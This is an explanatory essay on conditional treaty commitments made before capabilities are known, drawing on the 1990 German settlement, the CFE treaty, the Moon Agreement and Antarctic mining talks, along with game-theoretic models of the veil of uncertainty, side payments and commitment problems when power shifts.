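# Conditional commitments in treaties negotiated before the underlying capabilities are known

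## What a conditional commitment in a treaty consists of

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect, changes or ends once a stated condition is met. States write such promises into treaties when the bargain depends on something nobody knows yet, such as whether a technology will work or whether other governments will join. Conditional commitments appear in arms control, in space law and, more recently, in proposals to limit artificial intelligence.

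A simple example comes from 1990, shortly before East and West Germany became one country. On 30 August, the West German government, with East Germany's agreement, promised to cut the armed forces of the united Germany to 370,000 within three to four years. The cut would start only when another treaty, the first agreement on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), entered into force. Thirteen days later, the two German states, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States included that statement in Article 3 of the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1991). The CFE agreement had not yet been signed. Governments signed it in November 1990, and it entered into force in November 1992.

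### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty starts to bind when it enters into force, usually well after it is signed. Signing a major treaty normally fixes the text and little else. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature that still needs ratification does not establish consent to be bound, but shows that the state is willing to continue the process. (Routine treaties often skip the later steps, and then the signature itself is binding.) From the time it signs, however, a state has a duty under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for treaties, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

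A state commits itself to the other parties by ratifying the treaty. Between signature and ratification, its government has time to get approval at home and pass any laws it needs. For the German settlement, that domestic step was a law of 11 October 1990, published with the treaty in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Vertrag über die abschließende Regelung in bezug auf Deutschland*, 1990). The negotiators had left ratification on the German side to united Germany, which did not yet exist when the treaty was signed. Once a state has ratified, it hands a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers and informs the other parties.

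A treaty can set its own rule for when it enters into force. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* was to enter into force ten days after every state on its list had ratified it. According to the depositary's record, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Czechoslovakia ratified first, on 5 August 1991. Belarus and Kazakhstan were the last of the 29 states to ratify, on 30 October 1992, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November. The United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon and other celestial bodies* (1979), usually known as the Moon Agreement, needed only five ratifications. Austria supplied the fifth on 11 June 1984, and the agreement entered into force thirty days later, four and a half years after the General Assembly had adopted the text. If negotiators set no rule, the United Nations'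 Vienna Convention provides that the treaty enters into force as soon as all the negotiating states have consented.

States can cover the gap by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally, as the CFE states did from 17 July 1992, or by making a separate declaration. The German settlement ended the rights that the four wartime Allies still held over Germany, but it did not enter into force until 15 March 1991, months after unification. The Allies had declared on 1 October 1990 that they would suspend those rights from the day of unification until the treaty entered into force.

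### The six parts

The *trigger* is the event, date, measurement or finding that puts a conditional term into effect. For the German force cut, it was the entry into force of the first CFE agreement. The *certifier* is the person or body that determines whether the trigger has occurred. For the German cut, this was the Dutch government, which as depositary had the almost clerical job of collecting the ratifications, adding ten days and informing everyone. This left little to argue about, but the exact wording still mattered, because provisional application had begun almost four months before entry into force and, on a plain reading of the German statement, did not count as the trigger.

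The *duty* is what the promising state must do once the trigger occurs. Germany had to keep to a ceiling of 370,000 troops, of whom no more than 345,000 could belong to the ground and air forces, the only forces the CFE negotiations covered. The *schedule* is how long the state has to do it. Germany had "three to four years" from November 1992, so its deadline could fall anywhere in the year between November 1995 and November 1996.

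*Verification* is how the other states check that the promising state is doing what it promised. It is separate from the certifier's job, which ends once the trigger has occurred. *Exit* is the procedure by which a party can leave or end the commitment. The German statement provided for neither, and none of the settlement treaty's ten articles covers withdrawal.

Other documents supplied some of what was missing. In July 1992 the 29 CFE states adopted the OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (1992), which repeated the figure of 345,000 for Germany. The deadline was 40 months after the CFE treaty's entry into force, which fell in March 1996. Each state had to report its personnel numbers every December, and if inspectors found a different number at a site, the host had to explain the difference. The act was only "politically binding",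 not a legal treaty. It left out most naval personnel, so it did not cover most of the difference between 345,000 and 370,000. It was to last as long as the CFE treaty, which any party could leave on 150 days' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finding out what Germany had promised, who could check it and how it might end therefore requires at least three documents. Two of them, the CFE treaty and the Concluding Act, did not exist when Germany made the promise.

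### Kinds of condition and their effects

Conditions in treaties come in four kinds:

- A state of the world. The parties to the Moon Agreement undertook to set up an international regime for the Moon's natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible", in the words of Article 11(5), which *UNISPACE +50* (2018) quotes. Capability thresholds for AI, meaning stated levels of what a system can do at which a duty begins, also belong here.
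- Another party's act. Germany's cut waited for 28 other governments to ratify the CFE treaty.
- A date. The settlement treaty set the end of 1994 as the deadline for Soviet forces to leave eastern Germany.
- A finding by experts. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model principles for commercial contracts, has the example of a software licence that depends on approval by an independent engineer. What counts is the engineer's approval, even if the software would have worked without it.

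Contract lawyers would not count some of these as conditions. The UNIDROIT Principles define a condition as a future event that is uncertain to happen. A fixed date is instead a "term", as is an event that is certain to happen at an unknown time, such as a person's death. By that definition, the arrival of a technology would also be a term if everyone agreed it was coming and disagreed only about the year. The Principles also exclude the other side's performance of something it already owes. But states seldom have a court that can compel performance, so an act that another government owes is still uncertain, and it makes sense to count it. Fixed dates stay on the list because the circumstances on those dates are uncertain.

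The contract-law rule that a promise binds nobody if it depends on an event wholly within the promiser's own choice carries over to treaties more easily. An owner who promises to sell "if I decide to sell" has promised nothing. The German clause came closer to this than it looks, because Germany was one of the 29 states whose ratification the CFE treaty needed. By not ratifying, it could have kept the condition for its own commitment from ever being met. Under UNIDROIT's good-faith rule, a party that wrongly prevents a condition from being fulfilled cannot then rely on its failure. A signatory's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention protects less, because a government can end it by announcing that it will not join. Germany did ratify in December 1991, ten months before the last states did.

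When a condition is met, a duty begins or ends. Lawyers call a condition that begins a duty suspensive and one that ends a duty resolutive. All the European legal systems that descend from Roman law have provisions on both, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Condition and Time Term* (2012). Article 5 of the German settlement used one event for both purposes. Until the last Soviet troops had left eastern Germany, the only German forces allowed there were territorial defence units outside the NATO command structure. The Soviet departure ended that restriction and began a ban, with no end date, on stationing foreign forces or nuclear weapons there. A relaxation condition is an event that loosens or ends a restriction already in force.

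### What a conditional term is not

The ban on foreign forces in eastern Germany also covered forces "deployed" there, but the negotiators did not define "deployed". They added a minute under which the German government would decide any question about the word "in a reasonable and responsible way", taking the other parties' security interests into account. Because the term is vague, no future event will settle what it covers, and somebody has to judge each case. In a well-made conditional term, the duty is clear from the start, and only when or whether it applies is open. A careless drafter can make a term both conditional and vague, as with the trigger "about to become feasible", which also does not specify who should decide that the moment has come.

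A promise to talk later is weaker still. In Article XVIII of the CFE treaty, the parties agreed to continue negotiating, with limits on personnel as one objective, and to "seek to conclude" by 1992. They succeeded with the Concluding Act, but a government that had negotiated honestly and agreed to nothing would have broken no promise. In the German statement, the government "assumes" that the other participants will make their own contribution in later talks, which is easy to misread as a condition. If the others had offered nothing, Germany would still have had to make its cut, at least on the plain words. The Moon Agreement falls in between, since it requires the parties to set up rules that nobody has yet written once mining is nearly feasible.

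An ordinary fixed limit has no such condition. The CFE treaty capped each of its two groups of states at 740 armoured bridge-laying vehicles in active units, from 40 months after entry into force "and thereafter". Every treaty duty depends on the treaty entering into force, so that dependence does little to distinguish one duty from another. Once the CFE treaty was in force, the limit of 740 depended on no further event. The German reduction, by contrast, was due to start only when the CFE treaty entered into force, almost twenty months after the settlement treaty had.

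### Three kinds of ignorance

A treaty may be negotiated before anyone knows whether a capability is possible, who will have it first, or how dangerous it will be. Each of these unknowns calls for different terms, and each has a short example involving the Moon.

In 1979 nobody could say whether mining the Moon would ever be practical. Detailed rules for it would have been guesswork, so the drafters wrote a duty that lies dormant until the facts change. If mining never becomes feasible, the parties have given up almost nothing. A conditional term with a state of the world as its trigger suits this kind of ignorance well, provided that somebody can recognise the trigger when it comes. (Few states wanted even this much. A United Nations document of 2019 counted 18 ratifications.)

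Now suppose everyone expects mining to work, but no one knows which country will get there first. *Exclusion or Sharing* (2021) notes that countries have usually claimed new resources "first come, first served". A duty to start negotiating when mining is about to begin would help little here, because by then the likely winner may be obvious and may prefer the old custom. A rule that names no country and is in force before anyone arrives fits better, for instance that whoever mines first pays a fixed share of the proceeds to the others. The treaty can set the size of the share in advance, so only the identity of the payer is left open.

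When the parties to a treaty don't know how dangerous an activity is, the treaty should impose duties that start at once. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' Moon Agreement, states must take measures against harmful contamination of the Moon and the Earth and inform the Secretary-General of those measures. They must also notify the Secretary-General, in advance as far as feasible, when they place radioactive material on the Moon. If these duties began only after harm was proven, the contamination would already have happened. But the parties can sensibly make the strictness of the limits conditional, so that later findings tighten or relax them.

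A new technology can raise all three questions at once, and a term that settles one may leave the others open. For example, a requirement to give advance notice of radioactive cargo does not settle who owns the minerals.

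## What states gain by agreeing before they know who will be strong

A rule for sharing the Moon's minerals is easier to negotiate while every government thinks it might arrive late. States that sign at that stage can insure themselves against coming second, avoid a wasteful race, and strike bargains that take advantage of differences between their forecasts. A treaty can provide one of these gains without the others.

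### Two states and one technology

Suppose states A and B are developing the same technology and are equally likely to end up ahead. Without a deal, the leader gets 70 and the laggard 10. With a deal, they have 100 to share, because they avoid losing 20 to the race, for example through duplicated research or weapons that each side buys only because the other does. Each state's average payoff is 40 without a deal and 50 with one, so avoiding the race is worth 10 to each, even if it does not mind risk.

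Insurance matters only to a risk-averse state. Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows, such as the square root. The last column of the table gives the certain payoff such a state would accept in place of the gamble.

| Arrangement | Leader gets | Laggard gets | Average payoff | Average utility | Equivalent certain payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
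| No deal | 70 | 10 | 40 | 5.76 | 33.2 |
| 70/30 split | 70 | 30 | 50 | 6.92 | 47.9 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 50 |

A cautious state would accept a certain 33.2 in place of the race. An equal split is therefore worth 16.8 more to it than no deal. Of that, 10 is the saving on the race and 6.8 is insurance. Governments may not be cautious in this sense. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) assumes that they are risk-neutral, on the grounds that they are governments and not individuals. In that case the insurance is worth nothing, and the 70/30 split is as good as the equal one.

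Now suppose the two states wait, and A pulls ahead. A can get 70 alone, so it will refuse anything less, and B will refuse anything under 10. They can still bargain over the 20 that further racing would burn. If they divide it evenly, A ends up with 80 and B with 20. Before the race, the prospect of that late deal has a utility of 6.71. Even if A gives up the whole 20, the result is the 70/30 split, so 6.92 is the most that a late deal can offer. A late deal can stop further waste, but it can't recover what the two have already spent, and A no longer has a reason to insure B against a loss that has already happened. (The early equal split has a weakness of its own, since the eventual leader could gain 20 by leaving it.)

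### Trading on different forecasts

Suppose A and B no longer agree that the odds are even, and each puts its own chance of leading at 70 per cent. They can't both be right, but each expects 52 from racing, so it will turn down an equal split if it is risk-neutral. Both would sign a deal that pays the leader 70 and the laggard 30, because each would expect 58 from it.

A deal whose final terms depend on an uncertain event is called a contingent contract. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe it as a bet that builds on the negotiators' different expectations. One example is a chief executive's contract that ties pay to the company's share price. States can also bet on whether a technology will arrive. Suppose state A puts the chance at 10 per cent and state B puts it at 60 per cent. A can promise B a concession worth 20 if the technology arrives, in return for one worth 5 if it doesn't. By their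 own forecasts, A gains 2.5 on average and B gains 10. Neither has to persuade the other about the future, a disagreement that often stalls negotiations.

Bets, however, add to the risk that insurance removes. A state with square-root utility prefers the 70/30 split to the equal one only if it puts its own chance of leading above about 55 per cent. A bet on who will lead also leaves each side with a reason to race, because the leader still gets 40 more than the laggard (without a deal the gap is 60), so the deal may not save the full 20. And if A is eager to bet that a technology won't arrive, B may wonder what A's laboratories have found.

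Negotiators may also fail to look for such a bet. Kray and colleagues expected negotiators to find one most often when they explored their differences openly, and less often when either concern for the relationship or accountability for the result outweighed the other.

### The veil of uncertainty

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the general insurance argument in 1985. People choosing a long-lasting rule often can't tell which position they will hold when it applies, a situation called the veil of uncertainty, so they have a reason to choose a rule they could accept from any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements. As Kolstad and Ulph (2008) summarise it in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, uncertainty makes agreement easier because countries don't yet know whether they will win or lose and haven't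 fixed their positions accordingly. They contrast this with the economist Richard Cooper's 1989 suggestion that countries agree to solve a common problem only after they have resolved most of the uncertainty.

Another objection comes from the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, who found in 1991 that people may reject a beneficial reform because they cannot tell who will gain. In an invented example, 45 of 100 voters know that a reform would bring them 10 each. Among the other 55, ten will also gain 10 and 45 will lose 5, but nobody knows which. Each of the 55 expects to lose about 2.3 and votes no, so the reform fails, although 55 of the 100 voters would have gained from it. The veil argument works best when everyone is equally uncertain, but here 45 people already know their position and the rest expect to lose. A treaty that needs parliamentary approval could face the same problem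 at home.

### Models of negotiating before and after learning

Economists have tested the veil argument in models of climate treaties. Each country first decides whether to join and then how much to cut its emissions. Everyone benefits from every cut, so each country is tempted to stay out and leave the cutting to others. No outside authority can compel countries to comply, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it at every stage.

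Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before the uncertainty is resolved than after. Negotiating earlier therefore leads to better outcomes, and improved scientific information may do harm. Their model has three countries with equal costs. The total benefit of cutting emissions is known, and only its distribution among the countries is uncertain. All three join if they negotiate before learning their shares, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards.

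The payoff function that Finus and Pintassilgo use for the same problem shows why. A country's payoff is its benefit per unit times the total cut by all countries, minus half the square of its own cut. Suppose the benefits per unit will be 1, 2 and 3, but no country knows which it will have, so each expects 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stays out alone also expects 18, and in the model a country joins when the two payoffs are equal. Once the countries know their benefits, they no longer expect the same payoff as each other.

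| Benefit per unit | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if this country alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country with the smallest benefit leaves, no two countries will cooperate without the third, and the total payoff falls from 54 to 29. Side payments can prevent this, because the three earn 54 by cooperating, while the amounts each could get by being the only one to stay out add up to 51. If the country with the largest benefit pays 11.5 of its 36 to the country with the smallest and 1 to the other, all three prefer to stay in. Late talks fail in this example because the countries cannot pay each other, and agreeing before they know their benefits removes the need for payments.

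Na and Shin's result also depends on having only three countries. Kolstad and Ulph point out that agreements in this type of model never have more than three members, so full membership would be impossible with four or more countries. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended the model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

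Finus and Pintassilgo also allow any number of countries, and they compare three sequences. Countries learn the facts before joining, learn them after joining but before choosing their cuts, or join and choose without learning them. The second sequence is closest to a conditional commitment, in which states bind themselves early and their duties depend on later facts. If only the total benefit is uncertain, learning always helps, because countries can match their cuts to the facts. If only the distribution is uncertain and there are no side payments, countries do better the less they learn, as in Na and Shin. When both are uncertain, which seems the usual case, and there are no side payments, joining first and learning afterwards gives the highest total payoff if there are fewer than 32 countries. With side payments and at least five countries, it is best to learn everything before joining.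 In the 2013 journal version, Finus and Pintassilgo call the conditions under which the veil helps "the exception rather than the rule".

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?* (2010) reaches a similar result for cases where countries don't yet know which of them will be able to cut emissions cheaply. Without side payments, the best sequence for any number of countries is to join before learning their costs, because members can then assign most of the cuts to whoever can make them cheaply.

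Kolstad and Ulph reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, countries are identical, each either pollutes or does not, and all are initially unsure how much damage pollution does to them. An agreement is stable only if one member's departure would make the others go back to polluting. When damage is high, even a few countries benefit from acting together, so the stable agreement is small. Suppose twenty countries each gain 1 by polluting, and the damage each polluter does to every country is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Ten countries join if the damage is 0.1, but only two join if it is 0.5. On a scale where full cooperation scores 0 and no cooperation scores −100, their formulas give −80 if countries never learn the damage, −86 if they learn it before joining and −91 if they learn it after joining. Kolstad and Ulph also find a second, larger agreement that can arise when countries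 join first, but only if low damage is likely enough.

The two models differ mainly in what countries can do with the information. Finus and Pintassilgo let countries adjust the size of their cuts, so better information improves the cuts. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, learning can change only who joins and whether the members act. Joining before learning therefore looks more promising for a treaty whose limits can change as evidence comes in than for an all-or-nothing ban.

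Risk aversion doesn't settle whether to sign early either. It favours signing early in the example of A and B, but they have a fixed sum to divide and no outsiders to worry about, and few treaties are that simple. In *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2019) conclude that significantly risk-averse countries do better to wait until they have resolved most of the uncertainty before they join. In a 2014 draft, Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph had concluded nearly the opposite, that learning helps up to a threshold of risk aversion and harms above it.

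### When nobody knows where the danger lies

In all these models, damage grows steadily with emissions. But some dangers have a threshold, such as the amount of debris that makes an orbit unusable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people know that a threshold exists but not where it is.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips. Ten groups played each of four versions. In one, players knew both the loss and the threshold. In the others, the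 loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain.

| What was uncertain | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. The difference comes from the prices. When the threshold is known and nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on another 15 chips. When the threshold is unknown, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary return on a chip. The chip may cost €1. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group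 does best by buying all 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the others to buy them.

The players also made larger promises when they did not know the threshold. They proposed 166 chips on average and pledged about 158 between them, but bought only 77. Of these players, 82 per cent bought less than they had pledged, while 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold bought at least as much as they had pledged. A treaty signed under this kind of uncertainty could look ambitious and still fail.

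This narrows the veil argument but does not refute it. The players were identical, and none could tell whether disaster would strike, so no known winners hardened anyone's position. Their shared ignorance still did not help them, because it concerned the danger and not who would come out ahead. The players were also students playing once for a few euros, whereas governments can threaten each other and meet again, and Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against outsiders as a remedy. The size of the uncertainty should matter too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, set out a theory in which cooperation survives a little uncertainty about the threshold but collapses beyond a dividing line. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*,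 groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

### Minerals in Antarctica

Governments had a chance to agree on rules for mining in Antarctica before anyone had proven a deposit worth mining. Seven states claim parts of the continent, some of the claims overlap, and most other states recognise none of them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did not cover minerals. After six years of talks, the states with voting rights under that treaty adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in June 1988. It prohibited mining unless a commission first agreed, by consensus, to open an area. A smaller committee that included the state claiming the area, the United States and the Soviet Union would then regulate the work there.

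So far the case fits the veil argument, since rival claimants accepted one text while none of them knew whose sector held anything of value. But their ignorance was only partial. Each claimant knew what it claimed, and the industrial countries knew that their companies were the most likely to do the drilling. The reserved seats dealt with those known differences. The states may also have agreed because the gains looked remote and small, in which case not knowing who would gain most mattered little.

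The convention never entered into force. In May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign, and France soon took the same position. The convention could not take effect without these two claimant states. Both governments had come to oppose any mining in Antarctica. Two shipping accidents earlier that year, one off the Antarctic Peninsula and the other the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, had strengthened the environmental case. No discovery had prompted the change, and states still did not know who would gain from mining. That uncertainty had helped the negotiators divide control over mining, but it did not prevent governments from later deciding that mining should not happen at all. It may even have made the convention easier to drop, since no government had a known deposit to lose.

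Governments replaced the mining convention with the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which was signed in Madrid in October 1991 and entered into force in January 1998. It bans all mineral activity except scientific research. For A and B, this is an equal split in which neither gets any minerals, but neither has to race for them or fear that the other will get there first. Governments knew as little about the deposits when they accepted the ban as when they adopted the mining convention three years earlier, so their ignorance can't explain why they chose a ban over a licensing system. From 2048, any state with voting rights can call a conference to review the Protocol, and by then geologists may know more about where the deposits are.

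## Why early promises break when power shifts

Once state A is ahead, it could get 70 by leaving the equal split but only 50 by staying. Both states can work this out before they sign. If B expects A to leave, A's promise is worth little to B, so B may refuse to sign or may act against A while it still can.

### The commitment problem

In a commitment problem, a deal exists that both sides prefer to a fight, but at least one side can't bind itself to keep it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why governments go to war even though fighting destroys things they could have divided. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that essentially only two mechanisms can stop rational governments from settling. They may hide or misstate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to uphold the deal.

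Fearon models the trust problem as follows. In every period, A demands some share of a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period. Once its chance has risen, A will demand as much as B would rather give up than fight over, and no earlier promise changes that. The most A can do for B is to leave it the whole prize in the first period. B still does better by attacking at once if

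δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.8, the prize is worth 5 over all periods. When A's chance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, B never attacks, however cheap the war. When it rises from 50 to 70 per cent, B attacks unless the war would cost it at least 1.5, which is 30 per cent of everything at stake.

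In this model, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack. Neither state misjudges the other. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push further there. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

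*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory to the same mechanism. A rising state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could later win by force. Bargaining fails if power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting. If war would destroy a tenth of that total and both sides are very patient, a rise of more than about 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make bargaining fail.

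The same problem can arise without a war. Suppose B sees A pulling ahead and still has time to sabotage A's programme, which would leave each of them with 35 of the 100. A would gladly promise B 40 to hold off. But B expects A to leave it no more than 30 once A can get 70 alone, so B sabotages the programme and the two end up with 70 in total instead of 100.

### Shifts that the other side cannot see

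In Fearon's model, B knows exactly how strong A will become. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) examines states that choose whether to invest in military power. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that, as American inspectors later concluded, Iraq had largely abandoned in the 1990s.

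Uncertainty can also make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models with perfect foresight predict. This is compatible with the earlier result, in which a state hides something from its rival, because here neither state knows the future. Together, the results suggest that shared ignorance about who will lead is less of a threat to a treaty signed before a technology exists than a lead that one side keeps secret.

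### What keeps the leader in

A leader stays in an agreement if its share is at least as large as its outside option minus the penalty for leaving. In the example, the outside option is 70.

| Penalty for leaving | Smallest share that keeps the leader in | Left for the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |

A and B can therefore make their agreement hold either by adding a penalty of 20 to the equal split or by changing the split to 70/30. The 70/30 split gives up only a little of the insurance, but it leaves each side with a reason to race. Keeping the equal split and adding a penalty removes that reason, but someone has to impose the penalty. A and B can also combine the two, for instance with a 60/40 split and a penalty of 10.

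Without a court to do so, the penalty usually has to come from the other party. Suppose A and B also trade with each other, each gains 5 a period from this, and B would stop trading if A left. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing 5 in every later period costs A

5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 20

which is just enough to keep it in. With a discount factor of 0.9 the loss would be 45, and with 0.5 only 5. The factor reflects impatience, but also the chance that the trade will end anyway. A government that expects relations to collapse within a few years has little to lose by cheating.

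Slow detection also weakens the penalty, which falls from 20 to 12.8 if B notices the breach two periods late. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a general version of this condition. Agreements are easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect violations sooner, gain less from cheating and lose more when cooperation ends. Between equally powerful states, balanced terms are also easier to enforce than lopsided ones, because the state with the worse deal is more tempted to break it. A weaker state will put up with a more lopsided deal because it has more to lose if there is no deal.

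The threat of losing cooperation is least reliable as a deterrent after a big breakthrough, because the leader may no longer need what the laggard supplies. If the benefit of 5 per period came from joint research on the technology itself, it could disappear on the day A succeeds. Access to B's market or raw materials would probably keep its value for longer.

### Terms that move only as far as they must

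Economists have studied a closely related problem in labour markets. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, consider a risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse worker, who prefers a steady wage. Either can leave freely and trade at the market wage, which fluctuates at random. The best contract that neither ever wants to break has a range of acceptable wages for each market wage, and that range includes the market wage itself. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves just enough to return to it. Narayana Kocherlakota reached a similar result in 1996 for risk-averse people who insure each other.

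The same rule can be applied to A and B if the lead changes hands over time. Suppose that in each period the leader could get 70 alone and the laggard 10, or 40 each if they are level, and that leaving costs either of them 10. (In the full theory the penalty depends on the rest of the contract, but here it is fixed to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Period | Who leads | A's share must lie between | A's share under the rule |
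|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 30 and 70 | 50 |
| 2 | A | 60 and 100 | 60 |
| 3 | Neither | 30 and 70 | 60 |
| 4 | B | 0 and 40 | 40 |
| 5 | Neither | 30 and 70 | 40 |

A's outside option ranges from 10 to 70, but its share stays between 40 and 60. Under a fixed equal split, A would have left the treaty in period 2 and B in period 4. If the shares instead followed every change in strength, neither side would leave, but the treaty would provide little insurance.

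This suggests drafting treaty terms that stay fixed within a band and, at a stated threshold, change only as much as necessary. A larger penalty widens the band, so the terms need to change less often. Negotiators may object to period 3, when A keeps 60 although it no longer leads. But in the full theory, the prospect of keeping that share helps persuade a leader to stay. If the share reset automatically, the leader would have to be offered more while it is ahead.

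The rule is harder to use in a treaty than in an employment contract. A firm and a worker can look up the market wage, but nobody publishes what a state would get by leaving an agreement, and its leader has an incentive to exaggerate it. The drafters would need an observable proxy. The evidence also comes from labour contracts, where Thomas and Worrall report in a working paper considerable empirical support for the version in which only one side's commitment is limited, whereas here both A and B can leave.

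### A long future also makes bargaining harder

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time lose more by cheating, but they also have more reason to bargain hard over the terms, because they will live with the deal for longer. In his 1998 article, Fearon models this bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states both prefer either of two possible deals to none, but each prefers a different one, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in.

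In one of his examples, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the least efficient equilibrium, and the average delay is one year. His formula makes the delay inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it would be two years at 5 per cent and five years at 2 per cent. These figures assume that only two deals are possible. If the states can offer compromises in between, bargaining theory has no clear answer.

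Fearon finds this kind of holding out in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American arms output indefinitely. That gave the United States bargaining power which, he wrote, "should not be cheaply relinquished". Similarly, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. These cases fit the theory, but they don't test its main prediction, that states which care more about the future take longer to agree. Fearon thinks a small set of cases can't test it, because discount rates are too hard to measure.

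Fearon points out that governments bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result, so studies of negotiations miss the cases where enforcement looked hopeless. Many of these studies report that governments worry little about cheating, but this doesn't show that enforcement is a minor problem. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the arms talks were largely for show. Serious talks came later and dealt with things each side could check from a distance, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere (banned in 1963) and, once satellites could photograph them, missile launchers.

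Negotiators could make agreement easier by limiting how long the deal lasts, since Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the gains. But a shorter deal also weakens the penalty. If the trade between A and B were due to end after five periods anyway, A would lose only 13.4 from a break at the start and less from a later one.

Dustin Tingley argues that when power is about to shift, war becomes more likely the more likely the two sides are to meet again, because the declining side has more to lose from the bad terms it will face later. Fearon's 1995 model gives the same result. Suppose side A's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Side B never attacks if its discount factor, the weight it gives to future payoffs, is 0.7. At 0.8 it attacks if the war would cost less than 30 per cent of everything at stake, and at 0.9 if it would cost less than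 40 per cent. A long horizon therefore helps a treaty survive a modest temptation to break it, but may provoke early action if one side expects to fall far behind.

### Promises that both sides expect to reopen

The penalty of 20 assumes that B would stop trading with A after a breach. But B also gains 5 per period from the trade. If A gets ahead and demands 60 instead of 50, B can accept 40, or refuse and be left with 10 and no trade. B will probably accept, and A knows this when it signs.

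The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed the general problem in 1988. In their model, a buyer and seller can't describe every contingency in advance, so they revise the contract once they know the costs and benefits. The revised terms depend partly on who is stronger by then. A party that has spent money to make the deal work may get only part of the return, so it spends too little to begin with. Similarly, B might keep its own programme running as a bargaining chip with A, which would bring back some of the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

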